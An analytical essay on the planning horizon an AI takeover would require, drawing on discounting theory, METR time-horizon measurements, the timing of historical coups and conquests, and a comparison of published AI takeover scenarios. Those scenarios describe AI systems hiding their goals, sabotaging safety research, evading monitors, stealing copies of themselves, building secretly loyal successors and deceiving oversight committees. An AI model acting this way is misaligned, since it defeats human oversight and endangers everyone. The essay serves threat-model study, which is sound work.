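# The planning horizon an AI system would need to attempt a takeover

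## What does "planning horizon" mean for an AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future, and people cannot reverse it. An AI system's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it chooses an action, measured in steps or in time. A takeover seems to require a long planning horizon, since most stories about one involve gathering resources, hiding intentions and waiting for the right moment, but how long is much less obvious. Could a system attempt a takeover if it can do a week's worth of a skilled person's work but fails at anything longer? What if it can do far longer work, but its only goal is to finish today's task?

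The one-week system may lack the ability to take over, while the today-only system may lack a reason to. People describe both as having a "short horizon", and they also use the phrase for plans that have few steps or finish quickly. A claim that takeover needs "long-horizon" AI could therefore mean at least four things, and it could be true in some of these senses and false in others.

### Four quantities

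Building a house is a familiar project in which the four come apart.

| Quantity | What it measures | For one house |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Actions that must happen in order because each relies on the result of an earlier one | About 25 |
| Elapsed time | Calendar time from the first deliberate step to the finished result (for a takeover, to secure control) | 8.8 months |
| Goal horizon | How far into the future outcomes still matter to the agent | 30 years for the owner, one week for the electrician |
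| Task length in human working time | Hours that skilled people would need to do the work | About 3,000 hours |

Only the elapsed time is a real statistic. The National Association of Home Builders (2026) gives 8.8 months as the American average for single-family houses in 2025. Pro Builder's *Build Times Speed Up* divides this into 1.4 months between the permit and the start of construction and 7.4 months of construction. The remaining entries are round guesses, but the point holds even if they are off by a factor of two or three. Footings come before walls, walls before the roof, and the roof before the plaster, and a coarse count of such steps gives a chain of a few dozen. Three thousand hours of labor is a year and a half of full-time work for one person and under two months for a crew of ten. The people who help produce the house can also have very different goal horizons. The family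 who ordered it may want to live in it for thirty years, while the electrician wants to be paid on Friday, a difference of more than a factor of a thousand.

None of these numbers determines the others. According to Pro Builder, houses built for sale averaged 7.4 months from permit to completion and custom houses averaged 14.3 months, although both kinds need a foundation before a roof. Doubling the crew shortens construction and leaves the total hours of labor roughly the same, but it can't shorten the time concrete takes to set.

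The planning horizon is different again, because it describes how far ahead the decision-maker looks. A builder has to know where the drains will run before pouring the slab, since they go underneath it, but can choose the bedroom color later. So a project of 25 dependent steps may require looking 20 steps ahead at a few points and two steps ahead at most others. One of the main points in dispute is how much of a takeover would have to be planned early, like the drains, and how much could be decided along the way, like the bedroom color.

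### What counts as a takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes much the same outcome under the name "loss of control". AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. Carlsmith likes the word "takeover" less because it suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AIs with different motives could go rogue separately, keep fighting and trading among themselves, and still end up with all the power between them. The definition of takeover above covers both cases. The difference matters for planning horizons because a coordinated effort probably needs some agent that holds a plan for the whole, while an uncoordinated one may not.

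Carlsmith leaves out power that people voluntarily hand to AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts people passively ceding control as loss of control. Carlsmith's narrower definition is more useful for a question about planning, because an AI that is given power does not need to have planned anything.

Voluntary transfers of power still matter because they change how much an AI has left to do when it begins a takeover. Carlsmith describes a spectrum. At one end, an AI with almost no granted power escapes from a high-security laboratory and takes over. At the other end, AI systems go rogue after people have already put them in charge of companies, courts and armies. The confined AI has many more dependent steps ahead of it, so any figure for the length of a takeover depends on the starting point. Elapsed time, as defined in the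 table, begins with the AI's first deliberate step, even if people had spent the previous decade giving AI systems power.

### Episodes and reward horizons

The goal horizon is the hardest of the four to observe, and much of the argument about it concerns how developers train AI. An agent here is a system that acts, observes what happens and acts again. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error. The agent tries things, a scoring process assigns numbers called rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the training process scores the agent, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user.

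The reward horizon is how long after an action a reward can arrive and still influence whether training reinforces that action. It can extend beyond what the trainers call an episode. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit that the trainers chose to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the span of time over which training actually pushes the agent to care about consequences. Suppose the trainers treat each day as an episode, and each day the agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Depending on its details, the training algorithm may push the agent toward giving, in which case the reward horizon is longer than a day, even if the trainers didn't intend that.

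The length of training sets at least an outer limit on how delayed a consequence can be and still shape the agent. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, it cannot have penalized the agent for ignoring consequences more than six months away, because none of them happened before the last update.

That limit applies to the training pressure but not to the resulting goal. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins in the next ten minutes, or it might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. The second goal could score just as well during training, since grabbing coins now serves both. The reward horizon is ten minutes in either case, but the second goal's horizon is unlimited. *Scheming AIs* (2023), the longer report that contains this discussion, calls goals that reach past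 the span that training directly rewards "beyond-episode goals". A short reward horizon is therefore some evidence of a short goal horizon, but not a guarantee.

### Discounting

Researchers commonly set the reward horizon with a discount factor, written γ (gamma). This is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives after *t* steps counts as γ^t, so the agent learns to maximize

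r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its value per step. After 100 steps it counts for about 37% of its face value, and after 1,000 steps for about 0.004%.

A figure like 0.99 says little by itself, and two conversions turn it into a number of steps.

The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. An agent with discount factor γ gives the future the same total weight as an agent that counts the next 1/(1 − γ) steps in full and ignores everything after them. For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

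The *half-life* is the delay at which a reward counts for half as much as an immediate one. Solving γ^t = ½ for *t* gives ln 2/(−ln γ) steps, or about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) defines half-life the same way for an agent that discounts the past.

When γ is close to 1, the half-life is about 69% of the effective horizon, so the choice between them rarely changes a conclusion. However, the names are not standard, which can cause confusion. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, lists both formulas but calls the half-life the "effective horizon" and 1/(1 − γ) the "quasi-horizon". Hutter uses the example of γ = 0.95, for which the formulas give 13.5 and 20 steps, and says that such an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. A horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe,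 as Hutter points out, but far too short for chess.

The agent still gives some weight to rewards that lie beyond either number. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealized learning agents, defines the horizon more flexibly, as how far ahead the agent must look to capture all but a chosen share of the total future weight. If γ = 0.99 and the chosen share is half, the horizon is the half-life, 69 steps. If the share is 1%, the horizon is about 460 steps. Even 460 steps away, a reward a thousand times larger than usual would outweigh an ordinary reward available now. This matters for takeover because the payoff, which arrives only after the costs and risks of getting it, might be very large.

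A horizon measured in steps also has to be converted to clock time before it can be compared with months or years. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes an agent OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, does this by multiplying the effective horizon by the duration of one step. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds of game time, so a discount factor of about 0.9993 gave a reward horizon of about 180 seconds. That was a small part of an episode, which was a whole game and could last for tens of thousands of steps. If each step had lasted a day, the same discount factor would have given a horizon of nearly four years.

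These formulas assume that the discount factor γ stays the same at every step. That is the usual choice, but Hutter also examines discounting schemes under which an agent becomes more farsighted as it ages. The formulas give the reward horizon when γ is a setting in the training algorithm, and the goal horizon when γ describes how a finished agent weighs the future. The gold-coin model shows why neither horizon should be inferred from the other.

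### Dependent and independent work

The best-known measurements of AI ability use human working time as their unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, proposed the "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, in human expert time, at which they predict an AI agent will have a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure how far ahead the agent plans or how long it runs. A task that takes a human expert two hours may take an AI agent much less time.

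Work that takes many hours in total is not always a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words for a single fact is not a long task either, because a thousand readers could each take ten thousand words. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

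A simple test is whether more workers would finish the job sooner. A thousand mathematicians could solve the thousand problems in an hour. But if each problem needs the answer to the one before, the set takes a thousand hours, or 25 working weeks, however many mathematicians there are. A mistake early in such a chain can also spoil every later answer, unless somebody notices and goes back, whereas a mistake on a separate problem spoils only that answer.

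Building a hundred identical houses takes a hundred times the labor of building one, or about 300,000 hours on the guess above. But the longest chain of dependent steps is still about 25 steps long, and with enough crews the elapsed time need not be much longer than for one house.

Parts of a takeover might resemble the housing estate. Sending deceptive messages to ten thousand companies is a lot of work, but it consists of ten thousand short tasks. Other parts resemble the debugging, because each stage depends on how the previous one turned out. For example, an AI might break into a network, use that access to obtain computing power, and then run copies of itself to do something else. It would have to keep track of where it stands throughout. A takeover that would take people a million hours of work might therefore require a long chain of dependent steps or a surprisingly short one.

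The one-week system and the today-only system show why we need to compare what a takeover requires with what AI agents can do. A takeover requires some number of dependent steps and some amount of elapsed time. It also requires goals that extend past the end of the takeover, since an AI to which nothing after today matters gains little from power that arrives next year. Agents' abilities are mostly measured in hours of human working time, so comparing them with steps or elapsed time requires care. Even an AI that falls short of these requirements might be able to attempt a takeover without a long planning horizon. It might revise its plan after each result, use strategy absorbed during training, pursue short-term goals that link into a longer chain, work very fast, run thousands of parallel copies, or take an opening it never planned for.

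## How long have human seizures of power taken?

No AI system has taken over the world, so there is no direct evidence of how long that would take. But people have seized power hundreds of times, and historians can often date their actions to the day. Useful comparisons include coups d'état, in which members of a state's own army or government illegally remove its leader, and conquests, in which outsiders take a territory by force.

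Both kinds have three phases. Preparation runs from the first deliberate step to the first open move. The active phase runs from that move until the old rulers lose control or the attempt collapses. Consolidation lasts until rivals can no longer easily reverse the result. A takeover's total time includes all three phases, but stories about coups tend to focus on the active phase, which is usually by far the shortest.

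### Counting coups and timing them

The political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They concede that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but it settles cases like the Soviet Union in August 1991, which counts as a failure because the plotters deposed President Gorbachev for only three days. A later version of the data, summarized in *Coups and regimes*, has 491 attempts, about half of them successful. Powell and Thyne provisionally added the August 29, 2026 attempt in Niger and promised to code its outcome within a week.

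The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, also includes plots that were never attempted. Its 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026 consist of 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters who acted succeeded 54% of the time, or 41% if the conspiracies count as failures. The true figure could be much lower, because conspiracies that fell apart undetected aren't counted. It could also be higher, because governments invent plots to justify repression, which is one reason Powell and Thyne leave conspiracies out. Either way, the familiar claim that half of all coups succeed applies only to plotters who made an open move.

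Data on how long coups take are much worse. The Cline Center's description of its dataset lists the outcome, the type of people who started the coup and the fate of the deposed leader, but not the duration. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, a review of the first American edition of strategist Edward Luttwak's manual for coup-makers, says the average coup takes about 13 hours once launched. It doesn't explain how this figure was calculated.

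About a day seems a fair estimate for the active phase of a typical coup, based on a rough check of the list of coups in the 2016 edition of Luttwak's *Coup d'État*. The list has about 250 entries for sub-Saharan Africa, and all but a dozen or so carry a single date. Most of the exceptions lasted two to eight days, such as the failed attempt in Ethiopia on December 13–17, 1960. The longest, in the Republic of the Congo in August 1968, took four weeks. However, a single date can leave out a long conflict that came before it. Ethiopia's entry for May 28, 1991 is the day rebels took the capital after many years of civil war.

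### Why coups are so fast

Luttwak writes that a coup has "practically no time dimension". Commanders in a war can replace weapons, retrain soldiers and change their plans after a setback, but the leaders of a coup have no time to learn from what happens. They must therefore make nearly every decision beforehand, including where each team goes and what it does there. Luttwak advises against having a headquarters, since it would have nothing left to decide and would give the government a target.

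Plotters accept this rigidity because they are weaker than the forces that could oppose them. In the chapter *The Strategy of the Coup d'État*, Luttwak describes two groups whose inaction they depend on: people who could intervene immediately but prefer to wait and see who wins, and people who want to intervene but need time to assemble. A fast, anonymous coup is over before either group acts. If it stalls, people start to work out who the plotters are and what they want, and anyone who dislikes what they learn has a reason to resist.

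The number of dependent steps matters as well as the time taken. Luttwak divides the government's response into six stages. The police raise the alarm, their headquarters checks the reports, the political leaders call for troops, they discover which units are still loyal, those units assemble and try to confirm their orders, and finally they move on the city center. Each stage depends on the one before, and the plotters try to disrupt every stage by seizing telephone exchanges, arresting ministers and blocking roads. Most of the plotters' own tasks can happen at the same time, because the team at the television station doesn't need to wait for the team at the airport.

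Doing everything at once requires many people, even if they are a small share of the army. According to Time, 500 soldiers out of 10,000 overthrew the government of Ghana, and 3,500 out of 600,000 were enough in South Korea. The plotters usually have to recruit these people one at a time from the state's own forces. Luttwak calls the process unstable. Support snowballs for a while, but recruits drift away if nothing happens, and every new recruit might tell the police. Plotters therefore can't fix a date far in advance, and should strike as soon as they have enough units. The active phase is short partly because the preparation was long. The length of the preparation depends more on whom the plotters can trust than on the amount of work.

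After a successful coup, the plotters physically control the capital but not yet the country. Luttwak advises them to calm their own forces first, then the bureaucracy, then the public. The most immediate danger comes from their allies, because an officer whose tanks have just captured the presidential palace may want to take power himself.

### A contest over expectations

Luttwak treats a coup as something like a battle, which the more competent side should win. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh instead models a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. He bases this model on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

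Suppose ten commanders all mildly prefer the government, but each cares much more about ending up on the winning side. Each will then do what they expect the other nine to do, so the coup fails if they all expect loyalty and succeeds if they all expect defection, even with the same guns and political opinions. The plotters' main task is to change those expectations before anyone can check the facts.

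This would explain why plotters rush to the broadcasting station. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls the technique "making a fact", in which plotters announce that most of the army has joined them and officers who believe it join too. A broadcast works better than ten private phone calls because every commander knows that the others heard it. Singh also finds that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, which is consistent with this explanation because generals are better placed to shape what other officers believe.

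Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of this but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and the sample leaves out everything before 1950, the period from which Orbach mainly draws his counterexamples. In Germany on July 20, 1944, the conspirators kept assuring other officers that the whole army had joined them, but this stopped working once the radio announced that Hitler had survived, and the coup collapsed within the day. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city center. Some undecided officers had begun to lean their way when the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The rebels held out for about four days, mostly because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

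These objections seem right to me as a limit on Singh's theory, but they hardly affect the question of duration.

According to Luttwak, delay hurts plotters because it gives their opponents time to gather. Singh's explanation is that people take each quiet hour as a sign that the coup was never certain to succeed. A coup still under way on the third day has usually begun to fail. Orbach, drawing on Singh's study, writes that the Soviet plotters of 1991 commanded more force than their opponents, but Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the country that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who then canceled their attack on the parliament.

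### Seven cases

The dates below are the standard ones from general histories. The start of preparation is the least certain date in each row, because conspirators rarely record when they began to plot.

| Case | Preparation | Active phase | Consolidation | Long plan or unforeseen chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933–34 | About 9 years of party politics after a failed coup in 1923 | About 2 months, from Hitler's appointment as chancellor to the Enabling Act | About 16 months, to August 1934 | Both: a long-held aim, with heavy use of unforeseen events |
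| Egypt, 1952 | About 3 years | One night, and the king left three days later | About 2 years, until Nasser removed President Naguib | Long plan, moved forward when the officers feared arrest |
| Libya, 1969 | About 5 years | Hours | Months, including a foiled countercoup in December | Long plan, carried out while the king was abroad |
| Portugal, 1974 | About 7 months | Under a day | About 2 years, to a new constitution | Plan of some months, which grew out of a dispute over promotions |
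| Ghana, June 1979 | Days at most | About a day | None to speak of: the soldiers handed power to civilians in September | Unforeseen chance |
| Venezuela, 1992 | About 9 years | Under a day (failed) | None | Long plan |
| Turkey, 2016 | Disputed | One night (failed) | None | Planned, but for how long is unclear |

Preparation took anywhere from days to nine years, while the active phase lasted about a day or less in six of the seven cases. More preparation did not reliably help. Hugo Chávez and fellow officers in Venezuela conspired for most of a decade and had lost by midday. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings was in prison for a failed mutiny in May 1979 when other soldiers broke in, freed him and made him head of state. The Turkish plotters captured a major television station and broadcast nationally, much as Singh would advise, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone,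 and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast no longer decides the outcome of a coup in a country with many channels of information.

Germany differs from the other cases because Hitler already held office legally when the active phase began. Luttwak notes that the police had easily defeated Hitler's attempted coup in Munich in 1923, and that he later rose by political means. Once in office, Hitler took advantage of unscheduled events. The Reichstag fire of February 1933 gave him a pretext to suspend civil liberties, and President Hindenburg's death in August 1934 let him combine the offices of president and chancellor. Chávez followed a similar path, winning a presidential election in 1998, six years after his failed coup.

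Years of preparation are poor evidence of a years-long planning horizon. Hitler wanted power in 1923, but he could not have planned around the Depression or the Reichstag fire. He kept the same goal while his plans changed many times.

### The conquistadors

Conquerors start outside the state they want to control, as a rogue AI might, and they can't count on its officials to obey them. In a post for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests of the early 1500s to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can take over a large region quickly.

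Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him, but the city rebelled in 1520 and the Spaniards had to fight their way out. They returned with a much larger army for a final assault in May 1521, and the city fell that August, 28 months after the landing.

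Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush at their first meeting and gave orders through him for months. He then murdered the emperor and took the capital with the help of Inca generals. Rebellions and fighting among the Spaniards delayed complete Spanish control until 1572.

The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who helped the king of Portugal draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo considers the plan complete by 1513.

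Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of the success of these conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that came from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa. If so, an AI with a similar advantage over its opponents might not need miraculous technology.

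The most serious objection is that disease accounts for much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killed the emperor and his heir, and helped start the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, that Cortés had already taken the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox arrived, and that smallpox also killed Cortés's local allies. Another reply is that if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. But this assumes that a society's power falls in proportion to its population, and a society may lose almost all its power if its chain of command collapses. The objection is strong for Peru, weaker for Mexico and irrelevant to the Indian Ocean, where the Portuguese captured ports rather than whole empires.

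Cortés had a "small force" only if his local allies aren't counted. By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of their own side. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000. This looks more like a civil war between armies of comparable size, in which the foreigners ended up in power, than like 500 men defeating an empire. Kokotajlo agrees that allies were crucial and counts winning them as part of the skill. This seems reasonable, but then the example supports takeover by persuasion more than takeover by force.

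Another worry is that Kokotajlo picked three famous successes. He answers that three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors didn't have many failures. He had never heard of Afonso before writing the post, but guessed that a third case must exist, looked for one and found it. This slightly supports his theory, but someone who searches for successes will tend to find them, and there were failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose army Cortés defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513. The three conquests show that such things can happen, but are much weaker evidence of how often an attempt would work.

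Kokotajlo says the conquistadors made ambitious long-term plans but also improvised. Cortés had a goal that lay years ahead, but he knew little about what he would face. He could not have planned for the rival Spanish force, twice the size of his own, that landed to arrest him, or for the epidemic that came with it.

### One state and the whole world

A coup is quick because it leaves the state's tax offices, police stations and barracks in place, and most of the people in them obey the new leaders. According to Time, Luttwak's preconditions for a coup are a centralized government with a seat of power that can be seized, a passive population, and confidence that no foreign power will intervene. These conditions usually rule out federations and healthy democracies.

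The world as a whole is far from meeting the first condition. It has nearly 200 governments and no office whose orders they all obey, and whoever captures one government still faces the others, several of which have nuclear weapons. The figure of 13 hours is therefore closer to the time needed for one part of a global takeover than for the whole. The conquests fit this pattern. Cortés and Pizarro made their fastest gains by capturing an emperor whose subjects went on obeying him, while Afonso, who had no emperor to capture, spent years taking one port after another.

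An AI could narrow the gap by acting in many countries at once, since additional governments might then add work without adding much elapsed time. The gap could also be narrower if AI systems already ran much of the machinery of many states, because there would then be something closer to a single apparatus to capture. The need to consolidate power widens the gap. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if it lasts at least seven days, but a takeover has to be irreversible. Hitler's regime, which lasted twelve years after he took office, would not meet that standard, and neither would the rule of the Ghanaian soldiers who took power in 1979 and kept it for less than four months.

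An AI might differ most from human plotters in its preparation. The plotters in the table spent much of their time finding people who would join and not talk. Copies of one AI might share the same goals from the start, and then nobody would need to sound them out, promise them promotions or worry that they would keep power for themselves. The same would be true for a human coup-maker with loyal AI systems in place of officers. But shared goals are an assumption, since copies with different instructions or information might act differently. Developers could also set some copies to watch the others.

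Human plotters also waited for things other than trust. Chávez's group needed its members to rise through the ranks until they commanded troops, which took most of the nine years. An AI that trusted all its copies completely might still have to wait until people had put them in useful positions. Luttwak also points out that every preparation produces information that could reach the security services, and messages between copies would too.

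## How many steps and how much time do AI takeover scenarios involve?

An AI might skip much of the preparation that human plotters needed. The closest thing to evidence on how much it could skip is a small set of scenarios in which people who study AI risk describe a takeover stage by stage. An author who has to decide what happens in a given month, and what must already be true by then, has to work out at least some of the difficult parts.

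### Six accounts side by side

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the best-known outline of an AI takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, written for an online reading group on the book, summarizes its four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. The AI carries out the other three. It takes over most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities increase rapidly. Next it prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and escaping from human control if necessary. Finally it acts in the open.

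Three scenarios from 2025 are stories with timelines. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer describes an AI that hides its aims, spreads copies of itself beyond its developer's reach, provokes a war between the United States and China, and then releases a man-made plague. AI 2027, by Kokotajlo (who also wrote the post on the conquistadors) and four co-authors, has two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American AI company continues despite warnings and loses control. The third story, about an AI named Sable, comes from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, retells it chapter by chapter.

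*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by a team at RAND, an American research institute, works backward from human extinction to what an AI would need to cause it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, team member Michael Vermeer lists four requirements. The AI must adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions long enough to succeed, and keep operating without people to support it.

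*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes takeovers that people plan and obedient AI systems help carry out. In one example, the head of a government AI project replaces the staff with AI systems that answer only to that person. Those systems make every later model secretly loyal to the project head. The armed forces deploy these models, and the project head uses them to seize the government.

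The table describes all six scenarios using the same categories. Covert preparation is what the AI or the plotters do while everyone else still believes things are under control. The decisive act is the one after which people can't take back control. A stage counts if it relies on the result of an earlier one, and activities that run in parallel count as one stage. The stage counts are this report's interpretation. Only Bostrom numbers the stages, and another reader could easily count two or three more or fewer in the longer scenarios.

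| Scenario | Starting capability | Covert preparation | Decisive act | Consolidation | Elapsed time | Dependent stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | An AI that can improve itself | Makes a plan, acts friendly, escapes if necessary | Open action once it is strong enough | Part of the same phase | No dates | 3 |
| Clymer | An AI better than people at research | Hides its aims, spreads copies | War, then a plague | Builds its own industry | Under 2 years | About 6 |
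| AI 2027, race ending | 300,000 fast copies, each better than any person at AI research | Builds a loyal successor, which wins officials' trust | Nothing that anyone notices | Robot factories, a merger with China's AI, mass killing | 4 months to control, 33 months to the killing | 3 to control, 7 in all |
| Sable | An AI with long-term memory, running on 200,000 chips | Plants its plan in its own training, steals a copy of itself, gathers money and helpers | A pandemic | Robots replace workers, then superintelligence | About 6 months to the pandemic, 3 years to superintelligence | 6 to the pandemic, 9 in all |
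| RAND | All four requirements | Hides for long enough | Use of a threat such as engineered disease | Pursues the survivors without human support | No dates | A list of conditions, not a sequence |
| AI-enabled coup | Superhuman AI that obeys a few people | Builds hidden loyalties into later systems | Loyal military systems seize the government | Little detail | No total | About 4 |

The number of stages in a scenario depends on how much detail its author included as well as on how hard a takeover would be. One could condense the seven stages of the race ending into Bostrom's three, or split "build robot factories" into fifty. Each stage also contains thousands of smaller actions, many of which depend on one another, so an AI that could manage only seven actions in a row could not complete even one stage.

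### When do people lose control?

The stories disagree less about time than the table suggests, because their authors stop the clock at different events.

In the race ending, the company OpenBrain has asked its AI, Agent-4, to help build a successor by September 2027. Agent-4 takes its first deliberate step by planning to make that successor loyal to it. Safety researchers catch it the same month, when they find that it does better on some of their work after they add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. In October a whistleblower leaks their concerns to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway. By November the successor, Agent-5, is running inside the company and arranging for the committee to see only reassuring evidence. By December it is advising members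 of Congress, cabinet officials and generals.

In 2028 Agent-5 spreads through the economy and the armed forces, and by the end of the year its factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to merge into a single successor, under cover of a peace treaty. The successor kills almost everyone only in mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

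In AI 2027, about 33 months pass between the AI's first deliberate step and the killing of humans. But the scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. If a takeover means control that people can't reverse, this one takes about four months and has three stages: Agent-4 survives the inquiry, it builds a loyal successor, and the successor wins the trust of the people who could switch it off. The AI spends the other two and a half years consolidating its control.

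Sable's story takes a similar amount of time in total, but the steps in between are very different. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it overnight for 16 hours on hard mathematics problems. During the run, its way of thinking changes so much that the monitoring systems no longer recognize dangerous thoughts, and it works out how to plant its plan in the training that will follow. Galvanic releases it to companies within days. Sable then steals a copy of itself, finds computers to run it on, and tampers with a smaller model that the public will use. For the next two months, it quietly gathers resources. Three months after that, it is mainly concerned with rival AI developers, and it sabotages them. A pandemic follows, and robots gradually replace the dead. Three years after the overnight run, Sable understands its own workings well enough to make itself superintelligent.

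Sable turns to violence near the beginning, using the pandemic to remove resistance to automation, whereas OpenBrain's Agent-5 kills people only at the very end, when it already has what it wants. The exact point at which people lose control in Sable's story is debatable, but sometime in the year after the overnight run seems a reasonable reading. By then every advanced chip in the world is running Sable's smaller model to design treatments.

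RAND asked about extinction, which would take longer than gaining control because it is harder to achieve. Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would clearly threaten extinction, since people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. It concluded that extinction was possible, but that it would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident. One difficulty is that survivors would isolate themselves, so the AI would need to keep acting after society began to collapse.

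Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control could take billions of years to complete the remaining steps. This seems right, so an estimate of how long a takeover takes shouldn't include the requirements for extinction. An AI that rules over living people may never need to work without them, so RAND's fourth requirement might not apply to it.

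### Power that people hand over

What the AI has at the start makes the biggest difference to the number of stages. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data center, because it gains more by staying. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily business, and the company has assigned it the task it wants to corrupt. Sable has none of this, so it has to steal a copy of itself, find its own computers and get into a widely used product before it has comparable reach. That adds two or three stages, and someone could notice at each one.

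In *AI-Enabled Coups*, the project head benefits from delegation twice, first when the government puts them in charge and later when the armed forces adopt the compromised systems. The AI systems in that plan need no long-range goals of their own because the person giving the orders already has them.

Delegation shortens the list of stages but doesn't always save time, because officials have to decide to hand things over, and committees tend to decide slowly. In the race ending, they decide quickly because OpenBrain has a competitor three months behind and the government is terrified of losing. With calmer officials, the same three stages might take years, or the AI might never get past the first. It would have been stopped there if two committee members had voted differently, and the scenario's other ending, in which people keep control, branches off at that vote.

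### Factories, robots and helpers

Most of the calendar time in takeover scenarios goes into building things. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If it killed everyone before then, nobody would be left to run the power stations it depends on.

How long an AI needs to build up its own industry depends almost entirely on how fast that industry is assumed to double in size. The human economy doubles every twenty years or so. AI 2027 estimates about one year for a robot economy that superintelligent AI manages without outside trade, and somewhat less if it can trade with people. It suggests that later designs might double in weeks. Sable, once superintelligent, builds molecular machines that may double every hour. Growing a thousandfold takes about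 ten doublings, which would take two centuries at the pace of today's economy, ten years at the pace of the first robot factories, and ten hours at the pace of Sable's machines.

Nobody has built anything like the hourly version, and readers who doubt that it is possible have good reason to give the end of Sable's story much less weight. That doubt matters less for the earlier part, which relies on human help and on robots that people can already imagine manufacturing.

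An AI can use human helpers instead of robots. Agent-5 directs construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Sable earns wages by posing as remote freelancers, acts through people who don't know who they are working for, and designs its pandemic to spare those it needs. Using human helpers saves the years an AI would otherwise spend building robots, but any helper might realize what is going on. People also have leverage over the AI for as long as it depends on them.

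### Hiding and waiting

In the race ending, Agent-5 might be able to launch an open coup in December 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down and its position is improving every month. Its successor waits even longer. Because the AI spends some of the elapsed time waiting for better odds, 33 months overestimates the minimum time a takeover would need.

An AI could in principle wait much longer than in any of the dated stories. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a system that doesn't age could prefer to stay restrained and secretive for periods that people hardly consider when they plan, which would put the upper end of elapsed time at several decades.

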